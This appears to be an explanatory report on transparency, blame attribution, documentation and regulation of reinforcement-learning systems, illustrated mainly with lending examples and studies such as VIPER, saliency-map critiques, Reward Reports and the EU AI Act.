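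Effects on others can also be hard to see. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) extended the approach in *Epistemic Side Effects* to some effects on what other people know or believe, but they consider avoiding such harm an important unsolved problem.

The penalty can create a bad incentive. In the kitchen version, the robot is penalized for harm to others only when it finishes. Suppose finishing brings a penalty of 5, each step brings a penalty of 0.1 and γ is 0.9. Continuing forever then brings a total discounted penalty of only 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1, so the robot never stops. Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen if there is no discounting, every step is penalized and finishing is always possible. A navigation service has no final step, so it would need the version for agents acting at the same time, which counts others' rewards at every step. That version assumes the others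 follow fixed policies, but residents may respond by blocking the road or moving away.

Finally, someone has to set the coefficients, and a developer whose income comes from users has a reason to keep the outsiders' coefficient low. A negative coefficient would reward the agent for harming them. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) allows a separate coefficient for each person or group, with larger ones for those who expect the lowest returns, as in the Gini function. This would let a designer address externalities and inequality together, but the paper doesn't settle who should choose the coefficients. Residents have less influence over that choice than users, who can at least switch to another app.

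### Externalities and existential safety

Some researchers worry about much larger externalities. The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2020) argued in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* that making each AI system serve its own user would not be enough to prevent disasters comparable to human extinction. Critch considered harm to outsiders harder to detect and avoid than accidents, especially when several systems cause it together and the law can't find one responsible party. Critch rated fairness research 6 out of 10 and accountability research 8 for usefulness against such disasters, mainly because governments can more easily demand fairness or accountability once researchers have shown that it is feasible. Research on learning human preferences got only 1. The link from externalities to fairness is weaker, since a system can treat all its users equally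 and still harm everyone else. Paul Christiano replied that helping developers control what their systems try to do would reduce the risk directly, and that existing firms and governments could use such systems to represent groups of people. Daniel Filan objected that demands for accountability can be unjust or ineffective, for example when an industry captures its regulator. Critch answered that fairness is still a useful demand because people fight less when things are fairer. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, doubted that regulation had to wait for technical research, because regulators could already require AI developers to keep records like those medical companies keep, and block products that fell short.

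## What can be made transparent about a learned policy

A regulator that demands records of an AI system, as Holtman suggested, first has to decide what the records should describe. A lender that uses reinforcement learning could disclose at least four things:

| What the lender discloses | What an applicant can find out | What the applicant still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The reward | What the lender was trying to achieve | Which decisions this led to |
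| The policy | What the lender would decide about them, or about someone with a higher income | Why the lender benefits from that decision |
| The training history | Whose loans shaped the policy, and who took part in experiments | What the policy learned from them |
| The expected environment | What the lender expects to happen after each decision | Whether the lender is right |

A supervised credit model's loss, predictor and dataset correspond to the first three. The closest counterpart to the fourth is the assumption that new applicants will resemble old ones.

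None of the four is enough alone. The patient and impatient lenders described earlier had the same reward but decided differently, so a document that records the reward, like those Gilbert and colleagues propose, should include the discount factor too. A published policy goes out of date if the lender keeps training. The expected environment may not be written down anywhere, because many algorithms learn Q-values directly from experience without estimating transition probabilities. A lender that plans with estimated transition probabilities could publish them.

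### Why this action?

When a supervised model predicts that someone will default, an explanation can cite existing facts, such as large debts. Explaining an action chosen by a learned lending policy also requires describing what is expected to happen next, including the policy's own later decisions.

Take the earlier applicant, with a 75% chance of repaying a first loan and then a 90% chance of repaying a second. At a discount factor of 0.9, approval was worth 0.0875, but that number alone doesn't explain the decision. It helps to split it by loan and by reward component:

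| | First loan | Second loan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayments | 0.75 | 0.6075 | 1.3575 |
| Defaults | −1 | −0.27 | −1.27 |
| Total | −0.25 | 0.3375 | 0.0875 |

The lender expects to lose money on the first loan and to make more than that on the second. For the impatient lender, the second loan adds only 0.1875, too little to cover the loss on the first. A list of the applicant's features could not explain the difference between the two lenders.

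The parts always add up if the reward is a weighted sum of components. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves that in this case

Qπ(s, a) = w₁Q₁π(s, a) + w₂Q₂π(s, a) + …

where Qᵢπ is the expected return from component i and wᵢ is its weight. Every part must assume the same later policy π. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds the split by time step.

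*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) draws the reward components as bars, so that people can compare the advantages and disadvantages of each action. In a video game from *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the component for a gopher was 0.396 higher for moving left than for moving left while firing, and the component for the ground was 0.047 lower. The gopher component therefore accounts for the choice to move left without firing.

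Such a split can only show what the reward contains. The lender's reward leaves out the borrower's credit score, so no bar would show how a default damages that score. The parts are also forecasts, which may be wrong. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) presents a way to extract the chain of events that a learner's Q-values imply will follow an action. In blackjack, it compares a well-trained player with one trained on a small, fixed set of past hands, and shows the final outcomes that each predicts from taking another card. An applicant could use this information to correct the lender, for example by pointing out that they don't intend to take a second loan.

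### Copying a policy into a decision tree

Another approach is to replace the neural network with a model people can read. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the credit score is above 600, that ends in an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network.

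VIPER first runs the network, records its states and actions, and trains a tree on them. But one mistake by the tree can lead to states that the network never visited. VIPER therefore runs the tree, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the data so far. After many rounds it keeps the best tree. It also gives each state a weight:

weight(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

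Here V(s) is the network's expected return from the state, and the second term is the expected return if it first takes the worst action. Training the tree therefore gives more weight to states where a mistake could greatly reduce the return. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that played perfectly. A similar method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes.

Trees are also easier to check. For a simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a program to search for starting positions from which the tree loses. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. They added a rule to the tree and proved that the repaired version never loses under their model's assumptions. The original network didn't have this fault, but they couldn't tell whether it had others. The proof therefore protects people only if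 the operator uses the tree instead of the network.

A tree can also be too big to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules behind any action a VIPER tree takes, but people can't work through a deep tree. Smaller trees may perform worse. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its trees to a size of 1,024. They nearly matched the networks on most simple control tasks, but on HalfCheetah, where a simulated animal learns to run, the tree scored 5,023 against the network's 8,898. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, found that no type of policy offered the best compromise between readability and performance on every task.

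### When 99% agreement isn't enough

Small errors accumulate over a run. If a copy chooses the same action as the original on 99% of steps, and the errors are independent, the chance that it matches all of a 100-step run is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a copy of a policy agrees with the original on 97.9% of decisions and its errors are independent, it has about a 12% chance of matching the original throughout a run of 100 decisions. Real errors may not be independent. If they all occurred in a few runs, the copy would match the other runs exactly. An overall agreement rate can't distinguish these cases, so whoever publishes a copy should also report how many whole runs it matches.

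A mismatch doesn't always matter, however. Bastani and colleagues constructed an MDP in which the best policy earns 30 in the 30-step version. One copy differs from that policy in a single state and earns 0, while another differs almost everywhere and earns more than 29.

A copy can outperform the original. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a network with PPO to reroute electricity in a simulated grid with 14 substations, then copied it into a decision tree with 100 endpoints. The tree chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. It kept the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 tests, while the network did so in 37. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and chose some actions at random, while the tree always made the same choice in the same state.

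The network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the power lines were, and the tree mainly on how the substations were connected, so an engineer who read the tree to find out why the network had acted would get the wrong reasons. The tree looks promising as a replacement for the network, though in one test it briefly pushed a line more than 20% above its limit.

Even a decision tree too large to read can help with safety checks. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) copied the policy networks of simulated drones into trees with about 1,800 decision points each, which agreed with the networks 97.9% of the time. Their analysis of the trees put the chance of a collision at 0.3%, below the 1% limit. That analysis directly covers only the trees, so Farooq and Iqbal also simulated the original networks and found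 that the safety results differed by less than 0.6 percentage points.

### Highlighting influential inputs

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that most affect a network's output. One way to make one is to blur a small part of an image, measure how much the output changes, and repeat across the image. These maps became popular for explaining image classifiers, and researchers then applied them to policies that play video games.

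Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, checked how well saliency maps supported the explanations that researchers drew from them. In 11 papers they found 46 claims based on the maps, 40 of which proposed an explanation of the policy's behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

They then tested three explanations by changing the games themselves:

- In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The map highlighted a gap in the bricks, which suggested that the policy had learned to aim at gaps. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting didn't reliably follow the gap.
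- In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score, which suggested that the policy used the score as a guide. Changing the score in different ways reduced the policy's reward by different amounts, while the highlighting stayed much the same.
- Also in Amidar, nearby enemies seemed to be highlighted more. Moving enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

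Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest explanations but can't establish them. Their experiments covered only two games and one training algorithm, so the results don't show that every map is misleading. Six years later, *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still described the maps' use in reinforcement learning as mainly exploratory, and tried to make it more systematic by tracking changes in what the maps highlight.

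### Choosing situations to show

Since nobody can watch a policy in every state, another method shows a few selected situations. HIGHLIGHTS, a 2018 algorithm by Amir and Amir, picks those where the choice of action matters most. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives its measure of importance as

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For each selected state, the summary also includes what happened just before and after.

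This measure works better for games than for checking fairness. Consider a lender that earns 1 on a repaid loan, loses 4 on a default and lends to each applicant only once. An applicant with a 10% chance of repaying has an importance of 3.5, because approving the loan would lose 3.5 on average. An applicant with a 79% chance, just below the lender's cut-off of 80%, has an importance of 0.05. The summary would mostly show applicants who are very unlikely to repay and leave out the close decisions, where the lender could favour one group at little cost to itself. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV selects more varied situations, which might help.

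*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a related weakness, that two policies can look alike in the important states even if one is much better overall. It therefore summarises the situations in which they choose different actions. A lender could compare this year's policy with last year's in the same way and show applicants what had changed.

### Do the explanations help people?

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers 238 papers, only 55 of which tested their method on users. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) compared four explanation methods in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*. They trained policies to play Ms. Pacman with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They then asked 100 people to identify each policy's goal from an explanation. Guessing would be right 25% of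 the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the policy in a similar situation from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The two methods that showed later events did best, which fits the idea that actions need to be explained by their consequences. But the forecast of rewards did only about as well as guessing for three of the goals. It helped mainly with the goal of losing a life, the only one with negative rewards. The most common answer with saliency maps was wrong for every goal.

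People were also often overconfident, and their ratings of how well they understood an explanation didn't correlate with their accuracy. So a lender can't rely on customers' ratings of clarity to judge whether its explanations work.

Fluent language can make this problem worse. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, had language models explain three policies in a survival game. They used a language model to derive predictions from each explanation, such as what the policy would do without a certain resource, then edited the game state and ran the policy to check them. Ordinary language-model explanations scored about 0.99 out of 1 for fluency, but only 14–18% of the predictions derived from them were right.

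Kim and colleagues' own method runs similar tests before the user sees the explanation. If a draft explanation attributes an action to nearby iron, the method can remove the iron and check whether the action changes. The method raised the share of correct predictions to 46%, while asking the language model to reconsider its draft without such tests left it at 18%. Chatbots' written reasoning needs similar scrutiny because it may not match what produced the answer.

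A lender could run this test without risking a real loan by editing a stored application and recalculating the decision. The test only shows which inputs change the decision, not whether the lender's forecasts are right. Researchers also disagree about how to measure an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026), different criteria rank the same explanations differently.

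### Six properties that can come apart

A policy can pass one test of transparency and fail another. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, separates six properties:

- trace integrity: the record matches the run that took place
- lossless coding: the compressed record contains everything in the original
- rule coverage: rules extracted from the record cover the situations that arise
- behavioural agreement: two policies choose the same action in new situations
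- composition quality: a policy assembled from several policies' rules performs well
- value-model reliability: the estimates of return are accurate

Liu trained eight policies on each of two small control tasks, CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm). The records passed the first two tests. Replaying more than a million recorded CartPole steps reproduced them exactly, and the checking program rejected a record in which Liu had altered one reward. These tests show that the records are accurate, but not what the policies learned.

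To extract comparable rules, Liu divided each task's states into boxes (256 for CartPole). Each rule gave the policy's usual action in a box, if the policy had chosen that action there at least eight times and in at least 70% of cases. The overlap between two policies is the number of rules they share divided by the total number of distinct rules they have. It averaged 0.56 on CartPole and 0.096 on Acrobot.

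For one pair of CartPole policies, the overlap was 0.58, and their rules never conflicted in the 77 boxes where both had a rule. Yet the two policies chose the same action in only 51.4% of 10,000 new situations. CartPole has only two actions, so policies choosing at random would agree about as often.

The boxes may have been too coarse, since two policies can share a rule for a box and still differ in many of the states inside it. The rules also came from actions sampled during training, whereas the comparison used the finished policies. This mattered on Acrobot, where a policy assembled from the training-time rules scored −443 and one assembled from the finished policies' preferred actions scored −142 (higher is better).

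This is a single-author study of two small tasks, and the 51.4% comes from one pair of policies. It shows that policies that share rules can still behave differently, but not how often this happens. If the same thing happened in lending, a bank could retrain its policy from scratch, publish much the same rules as before, and still reverse its decisions on many applicants.

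## Who answers for a system that keeps learning

A learned policy can harm someone through a series of decisions, none of which looks serious, as well as through a single decision that the person can question, such as a bank turning down a loan application. Suppose that a repaid loan adds 75 points to a credit score and a default subtracts 150, as in the earlier simulation. Suppose also that a lender with good collateral profits from anyone who repays more than half the time. The lender then profits from a borrower with a 60% chance of repaying, but that borrower loses an average of 15 points per loan, or 150 points over ten loans, even if the chance of repaying stays at 60%.

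If the lender updates its policy every month, ten different versions may have approved those ten loans. Nobody wrote a rule telling the system to keep lending to this borrower. The policy learned to do so because the designers chose a reward that counted profit. The designers can blame the training data, the managers can point out that each update passed its tests, and the loan officers can say that they followed the system's advice. Accountability in Kun's sense needs a party that can explain its actions and face a sanction, so someone has to assign responsibility in advance or divide it afterwards.

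### Dividing the blame

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied how to divide blame among several decision makers who act in the same MDP and share one return. The shortfall is the best possible return minus the actual one. A blame method gives each decision maker a score, based on how much each possible group could have raised the return by switching to its best policies while everyone else carried on as before. They list several properties that such a method should have, including these:

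- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole shortfall.
- Validity: the scores never add up to more than the shortfall.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made by itself.
- Symmetry: people who could have made the same difference get the same blame.
- Invariance: someone who could have made no difference, alone or with others, gets no blame.
- Performance monotonicity: nobody gets more blame for switching to a policy that raises the return, if the others' policies stay the same.

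Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. Their proof uses two agents who each act once. To give it a story, suppose that two teams each run half of a lending system, and can leave their half alone, patch it or replace it. One replacement is enough to fix the whole system, but a patch in either half gets in the way. The returns are:

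| | Team 2 does nothing | Team 2 patches | Team 2 replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 does nothing | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Team 1 patches | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Team 1 replaces | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If neither team does anything, the shortfall is 2, and either team could have removed it alone. By symmetry and efficiency, each gets a blame of 1. If team 1 patches its half while team 2 still does nothing, the return rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. Team 2 can't improve on 0.9 by itself, and it adds nothing to what team 1 could achieve with a replacement, so by invariance it gets no blame. By efficiency, team 1 then gets the whole 1.1, which is more than its original blame of 1 even though it improved the result.

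Any method therefore has to give something up. Marginal contribution blames each person for what they could have gained by changing their own policy. The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, imagines people switching to their best policies one after another, and averages what each adds over every possible order. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a third method, average participation, which splits each group's possible improvement equally among the members who matter and then averages over all groups. In the example, the methods give these scores to teams 1 and 2:

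| Method | Neither team acts (shortfall 2) | Team 1 patches (shortfall 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 2 and 2 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 and 1 | 1.1 and 0 |
| Average participation | 1 and 1 | 0.73 and 0 |

Marginal contribution never raises a team's blame for an improvement, but it assigns 4 units of blame for a shortfall of 2. The Shapley value always assigns exactly the shortfall, but it raises team 1's blame after the patch. Average participation lowers team 1's blame here but leaves a third of the shortfall unassigned. It doesn't lower blame for every improvement, though. If patching raised the return only to 0.3, team 1's blame would rise from 1 to 1.13.

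Marginal contribution has the opposite fault when a repair takes cooperation. In one simulation, four agents could earn a reward only if at least two of them changed their behavior, and marginal contribution assigned no blame to any of them. The same could happen at a lender if protecting borrowers takes both a better reward and better data, since the team in charge of each could truthfully say that it could not have prevented the harm alone.

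Another simulation resembles human oversight. One agent steered through a grid of hazards, and a second used a model of the first's behavior to decide when to override it, which incurred a penalty. When blame was assigned using the Shapley value, the second agent could receive less blame with an inaccurate model than with an accurate one. A loan officer judged in this way could similarly receive less blame by misunderstanding the policy.

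An investigator also has to know each party's policy, and often has to estimate it from records. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that this uncertainty should never increase anyone's blame beyond what they would get if everything were known. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who preferred letting ten guilty people escape to making one innocent person suffer. In their simulations, using the best estimate of each policy typically gave an agent too much blame. A method that followed the Blackstone rule never did, but it assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew. A lender with poor records would therefore benefit from this method, unless it had a duty to keep good ones.

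These methods divide blame for the average return, while a borrower usually complains about something that happened to them. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) therefore looks at specific events along a trajectory. The methods also consider only consequences. Suppose two cars collide after one driver ignores a stop sign. The driver who ignored the sign could not have avoided the crash, but the other driver could probably have avoided it by speeding. The driver who obeyed the law would then deserve more blame if only consequences counted. Most people would want to know what each driver was supposed to do, and to judge a learned policy that way, someone has to write down what it is supposed to do.

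### Reward Reports

Gilbert and colleagues designed Reward Reports to record what the developers of a learning system intend, expect and later find out. A report has six parts. The right-hand column shows what a lender might enter:

| Part | What it records | Lending example |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, when, and whom to contact | The bank's credit team, from January |
| Optimization intent | The reward, other measures to watch, known failures | Reward: profit. Also watched: borrowers' credit scores |
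| Institutional interface | Who is affected and how they can contest a decision | Applicants can ask for a review |
| Implementation | The algorithm, data and retraining | Monthly retraining, discount factor of 0.9 |
| Evaluation | Tests and the standards to meet | Simulated borrowers, then one region |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, and a log of changes | Early review if group A's average score falls by 10 points |

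A model card, the better-known format, describes a trained model's recommended uses, performance and known ethical problems. If a bank issued a new card with every update, readers could see that approvals in group A had fallen, but not why the bank had changed the reward, what it had expected, or what evidence would have made it change course. A Reward Report begins before release and continues afterwards, and Gilbert and colleagues call its changelog the key difference from other documentation.

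They illustrate the changelog with an imagined deployment of a policy that smooths traffic at a motorway exit in California. The simulator covered 500 metres of road, which was too short for realistic traffic jams to form. The policy did worse on the real road than in simulation, which prompted a review, and the designers extended the simulated stretch to 800 metres. Anyone investigating a later accident could see in the changelog what the designers had known by then and how they had responded.

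Their main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and intended to improve using its users' feedback. Users could vote each message up or down and choose a reason for a down-vote. The researchers wrote the report with help from Meta's team, and it is most useful for the gaps it exposes:

- Meta had not published how often it would retrain the chatbot, and its criteria for doing so were unclear.
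- The design team had not specified any event that would trigger an updated report or a retraining.
- Users had no direct way to contest the chatbot's behaviour beyond down-voting and commenting on single messages.
- Users reacted positively to only about 4% of the messages from the largest version, and flagged about 1% as off-topic and another 1% as nonsensical or incorrect. The chatbot might therefore have been much worse than its feedback suggested.

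The changelog had little to record, because by January 2023 Meta had not updated the chatbot.

The project keeps a public collection of reports that outsiders can contribute to. These examples demonstrate the format, but they don't show that companies have adopted it, because researchers wrote the BlenderBot report and the traffic system's deployment was hypothetical. Companies also have a reason not to write such reports, since an honest list of expected harms could help someone sue them.

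### Feedback and foreseeable harm

A companion paper explains why the law needs this kind of record. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, distinguish three types of feedback:

- Control feedback runs from what the system observes to what it does. A lender's policy reads an applicant's score and approves or refuses, while its rules stay the same.
- Behavioural feedback runs from results to the rules. The lender sees who repaid and retrains the policy.
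- Exogenous feedback runs through the world outside the model. Refused applicants might stop applying, or turn to a lender that charges more, and the people who apply next year are then different.

Responsibility is hardest to assign for the second and third types. For example, if a person watches violent extremist videos and a recommender learns to offer more of them, it is unclear whether the viewer, the designers or the company should answer for its next recommendations.

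The producer would answer for this harm under strict liability even if nobody intended it, but under negligence only if it could have foreseen the harm and failed to prevent it. A producer accused of negligence therefore has a good defence if the learned behaviour surprised everyone, but the paper argues that a Reward Report would weaken this defence by making risks foreseeable. It gives the example of a fleet of self-driving cars that learns to exploit the traffic lights in a residential area. With dated reports, a court could find out whether the designers had failed to document the risk, the city had accepted it, or the fleet's managers had hidden it.

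This works best for behavioural feedback, which developers can measure. Exogenous feedback involves people and institutions that the developers don't observe, so they may in good faith leave the most important effect out of their report.

### Rules that name someone in advance

Regulators can avoid some of the difficulty of dividing blame by assigning duties before any harm occurs. The EU's AI Act gives most duties for high-risk systems to the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and some to the deployer, which uses it. Euronews (2025) lists assessing loan applications as a high-risk use. A bank that buys a credit system is normally its deployer, but it takes over the provider's duties if it modifies the system substantially.

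Article 15 of the Act, as published by the European Commission, covers systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must minimise the risk that biased outputs will shape the data these systems later take in, and must counteract any such feedback loops that remain. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) describes these loops as one way the data a system receives can drift from its training data. The lender that refuses low scorers in group A, and so never learns that most of them would repay, is a clear example of such a loop.

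But the wording leaves room for argument. A lender whose approvals satisfied equal opportunity could say that its outputs were not biased, even though its loans widened the gap in credit scores. A bank that retrains its model offline once a year could say that each version is a new product and that none of them "continues to learn".

The Act's other provisions, as adopted in 2024, cover records and changes:

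- High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically, and the logs must be kept for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Many loans default later than that, so a lender that kept logs for only six months could not explain them. The general rule also doesn't spell out that a log must identify the version of the policy or the probability of the action it took.
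- The provider's technical documentation must include what the system is designed to optimise for, which is the nearest the Act comes to requiring a Reward Report. It is meant for authorities, not applicants.
- A substantial modification requires a new assessment of whether the system complies. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. For credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

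Providers must also monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. According to Recital 155, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, one reason for this monitoring is that some systems continue to learn. The recital also counts breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights as serious incidents. But a breach may be hard to recognise if it consists of thousands of small differences between groups.

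None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them in July. They will now apply to stand-alone systems such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the trade body Leaseurope.

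The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure for planned changes, though only for medical devices. A 2022 law lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to approve future changes together with the device. In its final guidance, from December 2024, the agency recommends that the plan for these changes describe what they are, how each will be developed and tested, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, but a significant change outside the plan normally needs one.

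A lending regulator could borrow this idea, but it would have to limit the total change as well as each step. If a plan let each monthly update change a group's approval rate by up to two percentage points, twelve updates could lower the rate by 24 points in a year. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the one it first approved, instead of with last month's.

New York City's Local Law 144 takes a simpler approach to software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a rule that an employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The auditor compares groups defined by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the impact ratio:

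impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

The employer must publish a summary, but the city sets no minimum ratio. An employer can therefore publish a very unequal result without breaking this law, although other discrimination laws still apply. Because the law sets no standard that a tool could fail, the exercise is closer to a published measurement than to an audit.

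Like demographic parity, the impact ratio could be applied to loans without repayment data. It would be 0.67 under the first lender's rule, which approved 40% of group A and 60% of group B. But like cumulative parity, a yearly ratio could fail to show that a lender served only A for six months and only B for the next six.

The table shows how the three approaches would deal with four problems at a lender, assuming that the American rules covered lending and the EU's were already in force:

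| Problem | EU rules | FDA-style plan | New York-style comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender approves 40% of A and 60% of B | No fixed limit on the gap | Found if the plan tests for it | Found, but no ratio counts as failing |
| It refuses low scorers in A and never sees them repay | Covered if the system continues to learn | Found if the plan requires data on refused applicants | Shows fewer approvals, not the mistake behind them |
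| Monthly updates gradually cut A's approvals | New assessment only if the changes are substantial and unplanned | Found if the plan limits the total change | Found up to a year late |
| It approves 80% of both groups, which lowers A's average credit score | Depends on whether equal approvals count as biased | Found if the plan tracks credit scores | Missed, since the ratio is 1 |

The last problem is the easiest to miss, because people can find it only if someone decides beforehand to track what happens to borrowers. A lender that left credit scores out of its reward has little reason to track this unless a regulator requires it.

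## How to audit a learned policy

To audit an ordinary credit model, an auditor runs it on a test set of past applicants whose outcomes the lender knows, then compares its error rates between groups. Methods for auditing classifiers are still improving. For example, *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) shows that an auditor can sometimes learn about a classifier's biases even when reconstructing the classifier would be infeasible. However, every stage of the standard procedure can go wrong when the auditor applies it to a learned policy.

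### Where a fixed test set fails

A policy affects the population it is later applied to, and a fixed test set doesn't capture this effect. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a score of at least 600, and 80% of the test-set applicants in each group qualify, so the audit finds equal approval rates. If defaults on the new loans then push a quarter of group A's qualified applicants below 600, only 60% of group A will qualify next year.

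The test set also lacks outcomes for actions that were not taken, and this gap grows with the number of decisions. Ten yes-or-no decisions about one person can be made in 1,024 ways, and the records contain the outcome of only one.

Some harm builds up over many steps. Suppose a lender reviews each credit line every month and keeps 99% of group B's lines open and 97% of group A's. An auditor who allows a five-point gap would approve every month's decisions. After two years, 79% of group B would still have their credit lines (0.99²⁴), compared with 48% of group A (0.97²⁴).

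An auditor can learn little from a single decision when a policy chooses at random. If the policy approves two identical applicants with a probability of 60% each, there is a 48% chance that they get different decisions, so a complaint that "someone just like me got the loan" does not prove much. Suppose the policy approves applicants from one group with a probability of 60% and applicants from another with a probability of 50%. An auditor who sees only decisions needs nearly 400 applicants from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, while one who can read the probabilities needs to look up only one applicant from each.

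Finally, an audit takes time. If the auditor needs three months and the lender updates its policy monthly, the report will describe a policy that the lender has already replaced.

### A policy, an algorithm or a whole system

Before choosing a method, the auditor has to decide what to test:

| What the auditor tests | Question | Main methods |
|---|---|---|
| A frozen policy, which no longer changes | How does this version treat each group? | Estimates from logs, simulation, search for failures |
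| The learning algorithm | How often would it produce an unacceptable policy? | Repeated training, statistical guarantees |
| The deployed system and its users | What happens to people in practice? | Artificial accounts, random samples, monitoring |

A good result for a frozen policy may not hold for the next policy the same algorithm produces. In the CartPole study described earlier, two policies from the same algorithm agreed in only about half of new situations.

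A fair policy can also be part of an unfair system. Suppose a policy refuses loans to 20% of applicants in each group, and loan officers then reverse half of the refusals in group B but only a tenth of those in group A. The final approval rates are 90% for group B and 82% for group A.

### Estimating results from logs

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under one policy to estimate how another would perform. It lets an auditor assess a new policy before anyone has to live with it. The basic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records that the new policy would have been more likely to produce. If b is the old policy and π the new one, the weight of record n is

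wₙ = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)] × …

with one ratio for each decision in the record. Here π(a₁|s₁) is the new policy's probability of taking the first recorded action in the first recorded state. The estimated return over N records is

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / N

where Gₙ is the return in record n.

Suppose a lender has 100,000 records of ten decisions each, and chose between two actions at random every time. The new policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action in a given state. The chance that all ten decisions in a record match the policy is 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 98 records match. Each of these gets a weight of 1,024, and the rest get zero.

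If a group makes up 5% of the population, about 5 of the 98 matching records belong to it. If 3 of those 5 people defaulted, the group's true default rate under the new policy could be from about 15% to 95%. To estimate that rate to within five percentage points, the auditor would need about 384 matching records from the group, and therefore nearly 8 million records in total.

A useful warning sign is the effective sample size, which *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends checking:

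nₑ = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size in the example is 98. It would be much larger if the new policy stayed closer to the old one. If the new policy chose one action 60% of the time and the other 40%, the effective sample size would be about 68,000. With a 90–10 split it would be about 700, and the small group would account for about 35 of that.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, also describes a per-decision variant, which weights each reward using only the decisions up to that point. Half of the records match the new policy on the first decision, so the estimate of the first reward uses 50,000 records. The estimate of the tenth reward still uses only 98, so the variant helps least with harm that appears late.

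### What happened with hospital records

Medical researchers have the most experience with these problems, because they can't try a doubtful policy on patients. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) studied treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The policy chose among 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. Of 3,855 patients in the test data, only 25 on average had received exactly the treatment the policy recommended. Even for a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice, the figure was only 167.

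The 25 patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging about 15 hours compared with 52 hours for all patients. For a policy of never giving either treatment, the matching patients were those who had needed neither, and one estimator ranked this policy above all the others. A comparison between groups could be misleading for the same reason. If the matching patients were mostly mild cases in group A and mostly severe cases in group B, the policy would seem to favour A.

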